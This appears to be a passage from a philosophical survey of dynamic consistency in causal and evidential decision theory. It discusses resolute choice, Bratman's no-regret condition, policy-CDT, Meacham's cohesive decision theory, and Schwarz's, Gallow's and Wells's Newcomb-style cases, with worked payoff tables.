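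McClennen's case for resoluteness is practical. The sophisticated student books her study session, while the resolute student studies without booking. On Monday, the student values the first outcome at 3 and the second at 5. On Tuesday she has to study in both cases, but the resolute student avoids the nuisance of booking. So resolute choice does better than sophisticated choice by the student's preferences on both days.

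That is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives the student a reason to study on Tuesday. The comparison that favoured resoluteness was between studying with a booking and studying without one. By Tuesday she has already avoided the booking, so she can only study or go out, and going out looks better by 5. Schwarz's reply to Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* applies here too, since the student controls only her present choice.

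McClennen sometimes describes a plan as a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that bargaining requires reciprocity, and Monday's self will be gone by Tuesday and can't respond if Tuesday's self breaks the agreement. Holton worries instead that resoluteness leaves the agent too little to do when the time comes, as if she were a machine locked into its program. A defender could reply that the agent still makes a decision on Tuesday, which is to do what she planned. But then she needs a reason on Tuesday, and if the reason is just that she planned it, she could give herself a reason to do anything by planning to do it.

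### Regret at the end of the plan

Michael Bratman has tried to explain when a plan deserves to be kept, without treating the plan itself as a source of reasons in this way. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he considers someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner, she would rather have a second glass just this once. Bratman says that her policy only sets a default, so she has to justify departing from it, and that it isn't an additional reason to refuse the second glass. Such defaults are useful for people who have limited time to think and need to coordinate their conduct over months or years.

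Normally, a clear present preference for something else is enough to override the default, and to insist on the policy anyway would be what Bratman calls "policy worship". But the drinker also knows that she will regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. She is a planner who identifies with her future self, so she can take that regret seriously now, and it can deprive her present preference of its usual authority. (He has another argument, that a standing policy does more than a passing preference to hold a person's life together, and so has a better claim to speak for her.)

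In Holton's formulation, it is rational to keep to a plan only if, at the end, you would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. This *no-regret condition* distinguishes between some of the cases discussed so far.

| Plan | If she keeps to it | If she abandons it | Does the condition support keeping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on Tuesday | Glad, once the exam is over | Regrets going out | Yes |
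| Drink the toxin | Regrets a day of illness | Glad | No |
| Take one box, after the scan | Regrets leaving \$1,000 behind | Thinks she did the best she could | No |
| Buy neither box from the seller | Thinks both boxes were probably full | Thinks her box was probably empty | No |

The student's entry assumes that she gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight when she looks back. The last two entries describe agents who judge their past choices as CDT does, by what those choices could have caused. An agent who one-boxed on evidential grounds would presumably feel no regret.

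Bratman's condition therefore does little to help a causal decision theorist escape the problems with predictors, because the buyer regrets his choice whatever he does. He resembles Yuri, a character in one of Holton's objections to the condition, who is in love with Tonia when he is with her and with Lara when he is with Lara. Everyone involved agrees that it would be rational for Yuri to commit to one and stay committed. But he will regret either choice if he is the discontented type, and neither if he is the contented type. So the condition seems to ask for too much. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, differs from Bratman over which kind of regret matters, and explains the stability of intentions by self-trust. On this account, a person who forms an intention aims not to wonder later how she could have trusted it.

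In his 2017 paper, Bratman adds an explanation of why the later self should care. A person who carries out a plan over time is in some ways like a group of people acting together, because her intentions at different times refer to each other and fit together. If she wants to govern her own life over time, she has something to gain by resisting the second glass, since giving in would break this pattern. Drinking the toxin would not serve the same aim, because her later regret is part of the pattern too. Bratman admits that other aims may outweigh this one.

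He also mentions simpler proposals, such as Jordan Howard Sobel's idea that a person may just value steadfastness, and Rabinowicz's that choosing a plan may influence her preferences. Bratman worries that this amounts to a liking for tidiness. But all these proposals explain why someone would comply with her plan, and they are compatible with CDT. If the student values keeping to her plans at more than 5, studying is the better option on Tuesday, and on Monday she can predict that she will study. The agent in Newcomb's problem would need to value keeping her plan at more than \$1,000. Before the scan, CDT would recommend acquiring such a preference if she could. Someone who doesn't have it usually can't acquire it just by deciding to, so she still has to predict what she will do without it.

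### Plans as the objects of choice

John Pollock argues for evaluating plans using an example that involves no predictors or temptation. Suppose one button pays \$5, and four others pay \$10 only if you press them all in order. If you think there is only a 40% chance that you would press the rest after pressing the first, then pressing the first has an expected value of \$4, so by ordinary decision theory you should press the \$5 button. This seems silly when you could decide to press all four. Pollock argues that ordinary decision theory conflicts with the usual practice of choosing between plans by their expected values, and that a defence of this practice has to begin by showing that the ordinary theory is wrong.

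A causal decision theorist can reply that 40% is the wrong figure. Deciding to press all four buttons would presumably make you very likely to press them, and CDT counts this influence in favour of the decision. But if you would get distracted after two buttons whatever you decided, you should take the \$5.

Pollock also denies that agents should choose between plans by picking the one with the highest expected value. *Against Optimality* uses the example of an agent such as a planetary rover exploring unknown ground. Its possible plans differ in scope, so comparing them directly sometimes makes no sense. A plan for crossing one crater may have a lower expected value than a plan for the next month, but that is no reason to reject it. A plan's value also depends on the plans the agent has already adopted. For example, a plan to photograph a cliff is worth less if the rover's other plans will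 have drained its battery by then.

This is a sensible account of how an agent with many projects should plan, but it gives the later self little reason to comply when it would rather not. The button case doesn't raise this problem, because once you have pressed three buttons, pressing the fourth is obviously best. But when going out looks better to the student on Tuesday, so does a new plan that includes going out, and an agent that keeps improving its plans would presumably switch to it.

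### Policy-CDT and the peppermint

A causal decision theorist could instead build compliance into the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modification they call *policy-CDT*, under which an agent follows the policy that CDT would have recommended committing to beforehand, even though the agent made no such commitment. In the opt-out case, the buyer has four policies. He can pay the 20 cents to cancel, or he can refuse and then buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Refusing and buying nothing leaves him 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller predicted, so a buyer who follows policy-CDT never pays and avoids the certain loss.

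Whether committing beforehand saves the buyer money depends on when he commits. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and her offer on Monday. Suppose that on Monday he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box, and that a commitment made on Saturday would have influenced her prediction.

| Policy | Value judged on Monday | Value judged on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel | −0.20 | −0.20 |
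| Refuse, then buy box 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Refuse, then buy box 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Refuse, then buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

The best policy as judged on Monday is to refuse and buy a box, which loses him 25 cents on average, while the best as judged on Saturday is to refuse and buy nothing. Choosing a whole policy prevents the sure loss in both cases, but he avoids the average loss only if he evaluates policies from a time before the prediction.

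Suppose policy-CDT evaluates policies from just before the first decision in the sequence. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how awkward this is with an example. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, with no idea that anything else is coming. The being scans her on Friday and offers her Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Policy-CDT then evaluates her policies from Thursday, when a commitment to one box would have influenced the scan, so on Saturday she should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and she should take both.

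It is hard to believe that the peppermint should matter, since the scan, the boxes, and her beliefs about them on Saturday are the same in both versions. The example shows a drawback of giving up separability. A resolute chooser also lets the past affect her choice, but at least she once adopted the plan she is keeping to. A follower of policy-CDT has to comply on Saturday with a plan that nobody made, and which plan it is depends on where one says the story begins.

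A related difficulty arises if the buyer's wife receives the offer on Monday. His first decision then comes on Tuesday, when policy-CDT seems to recommend buying a box. She can foresee this, so she pays the 20 cents. The couple could avoid the certain loss by treating their two choices as one policy. But if her choice can belong to his policy because they share a bank account, it's not obvious why a business partner's choice couldn't belong to it too. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear how policy-CDT should handle the couple's case.

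### What one would have bound oneself to do

The peppermint would make no difference if an agent always evaluated policies from the same starting point. Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* works this way. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of her credences and utilities at the time and the options she has. She should perform the act that belongs to the strategy S with the highest value of

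CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w on S) iu(w)

Here w ranges over possible ways for the world to be, iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w, and ic(w on S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be causal or evidential, which gives two versions of the theory. Meacham prefers to read her "initial" credences as those she ought to have with no evidence, rather than those she had as a baby.

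The theory prescribes the acts an agent would have bound herself to, even if she lacks willpower and made no earlier commitment. Eve can stop after a hundred pieces of apple, because a strategy of stopping there is far better than one of taking them all. The agent can still learn from experience, since a strategy can specify different acts for different beliefs.

In Newcomb's problem, the causal version's advice depends on what following a strategy S can influence. If following S only means performing certain acts, then taking one box on Saturday doesn't influence Friday's scan, and the agent should take both. If S is like a commitment that the scan could detect, she should take one. Meacham says that the theory's advice matches what the agent would have bound herself to do, which suggests the second reading. Even so, no commitment she could make would influence a prediction made before her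 birth.

A natural objection is that it is reasonable for her to act on what she believes now, not on what she would have believed with no evidence. Meacham replies that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means what ordinary decision theory recommends, the objection assumes that ordinary theory is right, and if it means what the cohesive theory recommends, she is already being reasonable. He thinks we should choose between the two theories based on which gives more intuitive verdicts.

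But he admits that some of the verdicts are unintuitive. The evidential version tells an agent to take only one of two transparent boxes and leave \$1,000 in plain view. The theory also tells an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar to go there, even though she expects to start drinking if she does, because her best strategy is to go and not drink. This is bad advice for the same reason as the possibilists' advice to Professor Procrastinate. It is based on how good it would be to follow a strategy and ignores how likely she is to follow it, which makes sense for an agent who can count on complying but not for the alcoholic.

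Schwarz raises another difficulty with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are as before, but the demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the *original* problem. The opaque box holds a million if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Agents who do so get \$1,000 if they are disposed to take one box in the original problem, and \$1,001,000 if they are disposed to take both.

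Suppose both predictors are perfect and an agent is equally likely to meet either. If her strategy is to one-box in the original problem, she gets \$1,000,000 there and \$1,000 in the Revenge. If her strategy is to two-box there, she gets \$1,000 and \$1,001,000, which is \$1,000 more in total. So the best strategy depends on how common each kind of predictor is, which is hard to judge without evidence. One commenter on Schwarz's post argues that in ordinary life many people reward those they judge trustworthy, and there are very few vengeful demons. Schwarz answers that people in ordinary life also care about integrity, their reputations and each other, so they may have reason to cooperate even without a new decision theory.

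Meacham also sketches a version that would cover both the buyer and his wife. It evaluates strategies for every possible agent at once, using credences that belong to no particular agent. This removes the arbitrary restriction to one person, but it requires the buyer to follow his part of a plan for everyone, including people who have never heard of the plan and won't follow it.

### Valuing present and later acts alike

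Gerard Rothfus's plan-based CDT (2022) is a more modest change, aimed at Spencer's Two Rooms. It values present and later acts in the same way. When the agent is at the doors, ordinary CDT values Room 2 at only 26, although each box will be worth 50 to her once she is inside. If she instead values taking a box as she will inside, the plan of entering Room 2 and taking one is worth 50. She prefers this to the \$35 in Room 1, as Spencer's Guaranteed Principle requires.

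She also has no reason to deviate from her plan later, because when she reaches the boxes she still values her planned box at 50. In Ahmed's case with the free \$1,000, the same method lets the agent accept the money. The method doesn't make the buyer any richer, since he refuses to pay on Monday and then buys a box.

Rothfus shows that treating present and future acts alike isn't always enough to satisfy the Guaranteed Principle. The principle can fail when entering a room is evidence about what the room contains. Suppose Room 1 still forces her to take \$35, and Room 2 holds a \$40 envelope and an opaque box. A 90% reliable predictor put \$100 in the box if it predicted that she would enter Room 2, and otherwise left the box empty. She doubts that she will enter, and her credence that the box is full is 0.2.

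If she entered, she would become 90% confident that the box was full. She would then value it at 90 and take it over the envelope. But at the doors, she values entering and taking the box at 0.2 × 100 = 20, although she treats both acts causally, because entering would change her beliefs about the box but not its contents. If she considers only plans that she would carry out, she chooses Room 1 and gets \$35, even though Room 2 guarantees \$40.

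She could avoid this by also considering plans that she would abandon. At the doors, entering and taking the envelope is worth 40, which makes it the best plan, so she enters. Once inside, she has no good reason to follow the plan. She is 90% confident that the box contains \$100, and an observer with no interest in decision theory would tell her to take the box. She could have foreseen this at the doors, so she is no more able to intend to take the envelope than Kavka's millionaire is to intend to drink the toxin.

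## Which principles of dynamic consistency causal decision theory satisfies

In Rothfus's last example, the agent's best plan at the doors is to enter Room 2 and take the envelope, but she can foresee that she will want the box once she is inside. This looks like a failure of dynamic consistency, a phrase philosophers use for several different principles, some of which CDT satisfies. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes these principles for simple cases in which the agent is ideally rational, her basic desires stay the same, and she learns nothing relevant between her choices except what she has done.

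Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to pick it in a hypothetical choice between whole plans. A plan is *implementable* if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. Whether choosable plans are implementable depends on how CDT handles ratifiable options, the ones that still look best once the agent has decided on them. *Permissive* CDT lets the agent choose any ratifiable option, while *best-equilibrium* CDT, which Schwarz prefers, allows only the one that is worth most on the supposition that she has decided on it.

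| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out: every choosable plan is implementable | Holds, given two extra assumptions | Fails |
| Continuing: if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier steps | Holds | Fails |
| Step by step: if a plan has the best expected effects supposing that the agent follows it, then so does each act in it, on the same supposition, once she has performed the earlier acts | Holds, given the same two assumptions | Holds, given the same two assumptions |

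### Newcomb Insurance with a coin

The carrying-out principle fails in a variant of Newcomb Insurance, the case on which Ahmed's Insurance is based. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds \$100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before she sees what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on or against the predictor, for the same stakes of \$25 and \$75 as in Ahmed's Insurance. She is certain that the predictor foresaw her choice of boxes. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin, but not how it will land. The figures for the coin are averages.

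| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet on the predictor | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet against the predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Take both boxes, bet on the predictor | 25 | 25 |
| Take both boxes, bet against the predictor | 175 | −25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on the predictor | 75 | −25 |
| Toss the coin, bet against the predictor | 125 | 25 |

Suppose first that she can settle on a whole plan at once. If she decides to take one box, she becomes certain that the opaque box is full, and then taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks best, at 175. If she decides to take both, she becomes certain that it is empty, and then taking one box and betting against the predictor looks best, at 75. The only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. If she decides on this, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so the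 plan is worth 0.5 × 125 + 0.5 × 25 = 75, and no other plan is worth more.

Now suppose she makes the two choices one after the other. If she has taken one box or both without tossing the coin, she is sure the predictor was right and bets that it was. If she has tossed the coin, the prediction was only a guess, and she bets that it was wrong. She can foresee all this when she chooses the boxes.

| Decision about the boxes | Its value, supposing she has decided on it | Value of the alternatives on that supposition |
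|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 125 | Take both: 25; toss the coin: 125 |
| Take both boxes | 25 | Take one: −75; toss the coin: 25 |
| Toss the coin | 75 | Take one: 25; take both: 25 |

All three decisions are ratifiable. Permissive CDT allows her to toss the coin and then bet against the predictor, so she can carry out the plan. Best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box, which is worth 125, and then bet on the predictor, so she can't rationally carry out the only plan she could rationally have chosen.

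She gets \$125 without the power to choose a plan, but an average of only \$75 with it. Schwarz explains this by separating two effects of the extra control. Whatever the opaque box holds, the plan with the coin does at least as well as taking one box and betting on the predictor. If the box is full, both are worth 125, and if it is empty, the plan is worth 25 and the other pair of choices −75. But someone who can choose whole plans will toss the coin, so there is only an even chance that the predictor filled the box for her. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem provides better options to people who follow EDT, and the predictor here provides them to people who make their two choices separately. Schwarz shows that, given his other assumptions and outside some odd cases, best-equilibrium CDT violates the carrying-out principle only when control over the whole sequence is bad news in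 this way.

This makes the failure less troubling, but best-equilibrium CDT still ranks the ratifiable options exactly as EDT does, so the earlier doubt about whether it is really causal remains.

The table also shows why the step-by-step principle needs its supposition. While the agent is confident that she will take one box, the plan with the highest expected value is to take both and bet against the predictor. But if she does take both, she becomes certain that the predictor foresaw it, and she now expects to lose \$25 by betting against the prediction. The plan looked best only because she didn't expect to follow it, so under CDT the acts in such a plan may not still look best when she comes to choose them.

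### The same choices without the coin

Without the coin, no plan is ratifiable. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* concludes that indecision is the only rational attitude to the choice of plans, so the carrying-out principle holds trivially. The converse principle, that every implementable plan is choosable, still fails. Under best-equilibrium CDT, the agent takes one box and bets on the predictor, although taking both boxes and betting against the predictor is worth \$50 more in each column.

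The timing of the two choices matters, which is puzzling because nothing relevant seems to happen between choosing the boxes and placing the bet. It seems she might as well do both at once, and that looks like a single choice of a pair. Schwarz answers that the pair worth \$50 more differs from hers in both choices, and she controls only one of them at each stage, so she can't switch to that pair at either stage. If she made both choices at the same moment, she would control both, and the table of plans would correctly describe her situation.

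Schwarz also denies that the agent's preferences reverse, though she may seem to want to bet against the predictor beforehand and on the predictor when the time comes. She already knows beforehand that she will take one box, and given that, she wants to bet on the predictor. She does prefer taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, but she still prefers this after she has taken one box. The buyer in the opt-out case, by contrast, hopes on Monday that he won't buy a box on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he wants to buy one.

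### Two Buttons

Best-equilibrium CDT violates the continuing principle in a case Schwarz calls Two Buttons. The agent first decides whether to press one button, then whether to press another. She is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices and wired the buttons accordingly.

| Plan | Predicted "first button only" | Predicted anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | 12 | 10 |
| Press only the first | 12 | 0 |
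| Press only the second | 12 | 0 |
| Press neither | 15 | 0 |

The only ratifiable plan is to press both buttons, for \$10. Pressing only the first would bring \$12, but an agent who had decided on that would see that pressing neither would bring \$15. Once she has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible. Stopping there is now ratifiable, because if the predictor foresaw it, she gets \$12 whether or not she presses the second button. Pressing the second is also ratifiable, but it is worth only \$10. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore requires her to abandon her plan and stop after the first button.

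She can foresee that she will abandon the plan for two dollars more, and this affects whether she should press the first button at all. Suppose she decides to press it and then stop. She is then certain that the predictor expected this, so leaving the first button alone would bring \$15 if she also left the second alone, and \$12 if she pressed the second. If there is any chance that she would leave the second alone, pressing the first is not ratifiable. Leaving the first alone is ratifiable, but it brings her nothing. So an agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT could end up with \$0 because she can't rely on herself to finish a plan worth \$10.

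Schwarz doesn't see why the literature concentrates on the continuing principle. He asks why an agent's attitude to a plan should stay the same while she carries it out, if she could not rationally carry it out. The question is fair, but in Two Buttons the change of attitude stops her from carrying out the plan.

### What the proofs assume

Permissive CDT satisfies the continuing principle because of how it compares plans that begin the same way. Suppose a plan is ratifiable and the agent has carried out its first steps.

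1. Supposing that she will act differently from now on doesn't change what she has already done.
2. So comparing the ways of finishing gives the same results as comparing the whole plans that begin with those steps.
3. She updates her credences on her own acts in the standard way, so her credences now, supposing that she finishes the plan, are the ones she had at the start, supposing that she would follow all of it.
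4. The plan was at least as good as its rivals on those credences, so the rest of it is at least as good as the other ways of finishing.

Most causal decision theorists would accept these steps, which show that the rest of the plan is still ratifiable. Permissive CDT requires nothing more. Best-equilibrium CDT also requires comparing the rest of the plan with other ratifiable options, and Two Buttons shows that an option can become ratifiable once another is no longer available.

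The step-by-step principle is harder to prove, because performing one act doesn't settle which acts will follow. Schwarz uses two further assumptions, and he regards neither as obvious. Under *Future Determinacy*, the agent is always certain what she would do later if she made a given choice now. A rational agent can often work this out, but not if two later options are equally good and she doesn't know which she would pick.

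Because of such a tie, the best plan can begin with an act that is not the best first act. Suppose that a hidden state is equally likely to be red or blue, and that the agent's plan is worth 6 either way. She could instead open a second menu and pick either the red prize, worth 10 if the state is red and otherwise nothing, or the blue prize, worth 10 if the state is blue. Opening the menu and picking red has an expected value of 5, as does opening it and picking blue, so her plan is better than both. But if the hidden state also influences how she breaks ties, so that she would pick red when the state is red and blue when it is blue, then opening the menu is worth 10.

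Schwarz calls such cases bizarre. They are unusual for a perfectly rational agent, since they require a tie, or some other choice that rationality leaves open, and she must resolve it in a way that correlates with the payoffs. But a predictor who can detect someone's habits could easily arrange such a case.

*Strong Centring* is the assumption that if an agent is certain that she will do one thing now and another later, she is also certain that she *would* do the later thing if she did the first. More generally, if two things both happen, then the second would have happened if the first had. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. Strong Centring implies that it would have landed heads if tossed, although one might think that it could just as well have landed tails. Fusco notes in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's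 version of CDT is committed to this principle but that some philosophers reject it. Those who reject it can still accept the proof of the continuing principle, which doesn't use Strong Centring.

### Gallow's challenge

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow objects that an agent might pick one of three boxes and then have the option of paying \$60 to swap it for the next. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that x is her credence that she will keep her first box. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60, so CDT requires her to swap. But any plan that includes a swap is \$60 worse than asking for the final box at the start. So a plan is permissible only if it involves keeping the first box, and she can't rationally carry out such a plan.

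Schwarz replies that the agent can't rationally choose any of the plans, because none is ratifiable, and should stay undecided between the three that involve keeping the first box. If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, all three predictions are equally likely and she should keep whatever box she ends up with. If the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she has to pay. The same goes for an agent who uses a randomising device whose outcome the predictor can foresee. But when such an agent sees which box she has, she learns something she couldn't have foreseen, so her case falls outside the principles' conditions. Schwarz tentatively thinks that if she didn't see which box it was, she should keep it.

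That view seems mistaken, because the calculation doesn't depend on her knowing which box she has. As long as the predictor foresaw which box she would end up with, swapping is worth \$40 more than keeping. A better defence would deny that she could rationally have planned to randomise and keep the box. If we suppose that she follows this plan and hold the device's outcome fixed, randomising and then swapping would have brought her \$40 more, so the plan isn't ratifiable. This saves the continuing principle, but only because she has no choosable plan. Gallow suggests that there should be at least *some* plan that an agent may both choose and carry out, and here CDT doesn't provide one. Schwarz concedes that the case is worrying, and that the continuing principle appears to fail if "choosable" covers plans that an agent may carry out without being able to choose them.

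### When a smaller menu poses a different decision

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow considers a principle that links one-off choices with choices in stages. Suppose a diner is choosing between chicken, steak and fish, and it is permissible for her to order the steak. If the waiter instead asks whether she wants fish, and will offer chicken or steak if she declines, it is permissible for her to decline the fish. In general, if an agent is permitted not to choose X from X, Y and Z, she is also permitted to reject X in favor of a later choice between Y and Z. The principle applies only if the agent is certain to remain rational, keep her desires and learn nothing unexpected.

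CDT seems to violate it in the three-box case. As in the version where the fee comes first, CDT requires an agent to take A rather than choose later between B and C, and to take B rather than choose later between A and C. Now suppose she faces all three boxes at once.

1. Either she may choose B or she may not.
2. If she may, then she may leave A, and by the principle she may also pass over A in the staged choice. But CDT requires her to take A there.
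3. If she may not, then she may leave B (assuming that at least one box is permissible), and by the principle she may also pass over B in the staged choice. But CDT requires her to take B there.

Gallow's solution is to deny that the choice between two boxes is part of the choice between three. A guest at her boss's house might ask for soda when offered soda or beer, because she doesn't want to look like a drinker. If the boss also offers whiskey, she might ask for beer, to seem neither too strict nor too wild. Her choices are consistent, because the offer of whiskey changes what asking for beer would signal. Adding box C doesn't change the contents of the other boxes or the predictor's reliability, but it creates a new chain of preferences, in which A is better than C and C is better than B. Gallow takes this as a new reason to prefer A to B. So he proposes that a smaller decision is part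 of a larger one only if the added options don't create a cycle of preferences with the old ones.

With this restriction, the principle about staged choices no longer applies to the three boxes. Gallow rejects the simpler idea that two decisions differ whenever the agent's credences about her own choice differ. Under that idea, as long as she left every option open, no decision would be part of a larger one, and the principle would never apply. He also rejects distinguishing decisions by her unconditional credences about the prediction, because these change as she deliberates, so she would move from one decision to another just by thinking.

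The restriction is well motivated, but it saves the principle by ensuring that it no longer applies to the troublesome case. Gallow acknowledges that the restriction does nothing about the \$60. He also shows that it doesn't fully rescue orthodox CDT. In his example, boxes F and F\* each hold \$50 if the predictor expected the agent to take either of them, and box G holds \$60 if the predictor expected her to take G. Otherwise the boxes are empty. The predictor is 80% reliable. If the agent starts out evenly divided between the three boxes, she is 60% confident that F is full, so F is worth 30 and G is worth 24. If F\* isn't available and she is evenly divided between F and G, F is worth 25 and G is worth 30. Adding a duplicate of F therefore makes F permissible without creating a cycle.

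### Acts as interventions

CDT can satisfy a stronger kind of consistency if the agent treats all her acts, present and future, as interventions. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, study an agent whose causal beliefs take the form of equations. An act sets a variable to a value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose she prefers opening the window and turning the heating up to opening the window and turning the heating down. Then she must still prefer turning the heating up once she has opened the window, because setting the window and then the heating has the same result as setting both together.

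This is guaranteed only for acts that set variables outright. A conditional act such as "Turn the heating up if the room is cold" can have different results before and after she opens the window. Halpern and Piermont also expect some of the consistency to disappear in models like Lewis's, which evaluate an act at the most similar possible world in which the agent performs it. Moving to that world changes which other worlds count as similar, so taking two steps in sequence may lead to a different world than taking them together.

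Such an agent ignores the evidence her acts give about their causes. Like the buyer who ignored that evidence on both days, she can be consistent and still predict her own choices badly.

### Evidential inconsistencies

EDT handles both Newcomb Insurance and Two Buttons. In Newcomb Insurance, its best plan is to take one box and bet on the predictor, which it values at 125, and it recommends the same two acts when the agent chooses them one at a time. After an EDT agent performs the first act of a plan, if she has learned nothing else, she gives the rest of the plan the same value she gave the whole plan at the start, because in both cases she treats the entire sequence as evidence. EDT therefore avoids these problems under Schwarz's conditions.

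EDT runs into trouble when the agent can learn something between her choices, as when she paid not to hear what Oliver could see. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, but must pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, taking one box without looking is worth \$900,000 under EDT, before the fee. Looking and then taking one box whatever she sees would be worth the same and save the fee. But she can't rationally carry out that plan, because once she knows what the box holds, taking both is worth \$1,000 more. She therefore expects to take both if she looks, which is worth only \$101,000, so she would pay up to \$799,000 not to look.

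Followers of EDT who pay a small fee still end up much richer than followers of CDT, who look for free and usually find an empty box, so Wells doesn't count this as an argument that EDT makes people poor. Because the predictor favours one group over the other, their winnings don't reliably show who chose well. Wells therefore designs a case in which everyone has the same opportunities.

A box contains either a cheque for \$6,000 or an invoice for \$4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for \$3,000, with no added benefit from paying. A predictor has predicted which she will do and set a light as follows.

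| | Predicted that she would buy | Predicted that she would take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | On or off, by a coin toss | On |
| Box contains the invoice | Off | On or off, by a coin toss |

The agent can look at the light before she decides about the box, or pay \$2,000 to decide without looking. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that she follows EDT. If she looks and the light is on, buying the box would be evidence that the predictor foresaw the purchase. The light is never on when the predictor both expected a purchase and put the invoice in the box, so buying would show that the box contains the cheque and would leave her with \$3,000. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the invoice and is worth about \$2,667, so she buys. If the light is off, taking the box for free would show that it contains the invoice, so this option is worth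 −\$4,000. Buying is worth about −\$3,667, so she buys in this case too.

Before she looks, she would rather take the box for free, which is worth \$1,000 on average, than buy it, which is worth −\$2,000. She foresees that she will buy the box if she sees the light, so she pays \$2,000 not to see it, takes the box for free and loses \$1,000 on average. An agent who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains \$1,000 on average. Neither the prediction nor the choice affects what is in the box, so the CDT agent's better result can't come from better opportunities.

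A defender of EDT could say, as Arntzenius and colleagues say of Eve, that the agent suffers only because she can't bind herself. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't bind herself either and still does better, so the inability to bind oneself can't explain why the follower of EDT does worse. Like Meacham, he finds the excuse plausible only for bad results that followers of any theory could avoid only by binding themselves.

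Wells claims that EDT makes people poorer even when opportunities are equal. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues that Wells has not described a problem in which this is true. He derives four possible decision problems from Wells's story and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Even if he is right, EDT would still lead an agent to pay not to look inside Newcomb's box, so it would still be dynamically inconsistent.

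Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, points out that orthodox CDT, like evidential decision theory, may forbid an agent to take free evidence in sequences of choices where looking is itself a sign of how things stand. For example, a predictor might fill a box only for people who don't look. He argues that, on plausible assumptions, a minimal version of CDT that requires ratifiability does better.

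Rothfus's *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* generalises the point. Given the epistemic assumptions behind the charges against CDT and EDT, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent. A theorist who accepts the result can give up one of the postulates, question the assumptions, or stop treating dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality. Questioning the assumptions would mean asking whether a deliberating agent should treat her own act as evidence about things it doesn't influence. One reason to doubt that she should is Joyce's view that agents can create evidence about their immediate acts that outweighs earlier correlations, but this view would also eliminate many of the cases in which CDT and EDT disagree.

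Widespread inconsistency is less surprising given the variant of Newcomb's problem with a brain scan and transparent boxes. There, CDT and EDT both recommend committing to one box before the scan and taking both boxes after it. Meacham's evidential version of cohesive decision theory avoids this reversal, but only by requiring the agent to leave \$1,000 behind.

If inconsistency is this hard to avoid, then by Meacham and Wells's standard it doesn't count against CDT or EDT in particular. But the 20 cents that the buyer pays under CDT can still count against CDT, because a follower of EDT would keep the money. The \$2,000 that Wells's agent pays under EDT can also count against EDT, if Wells describes the case correctly.
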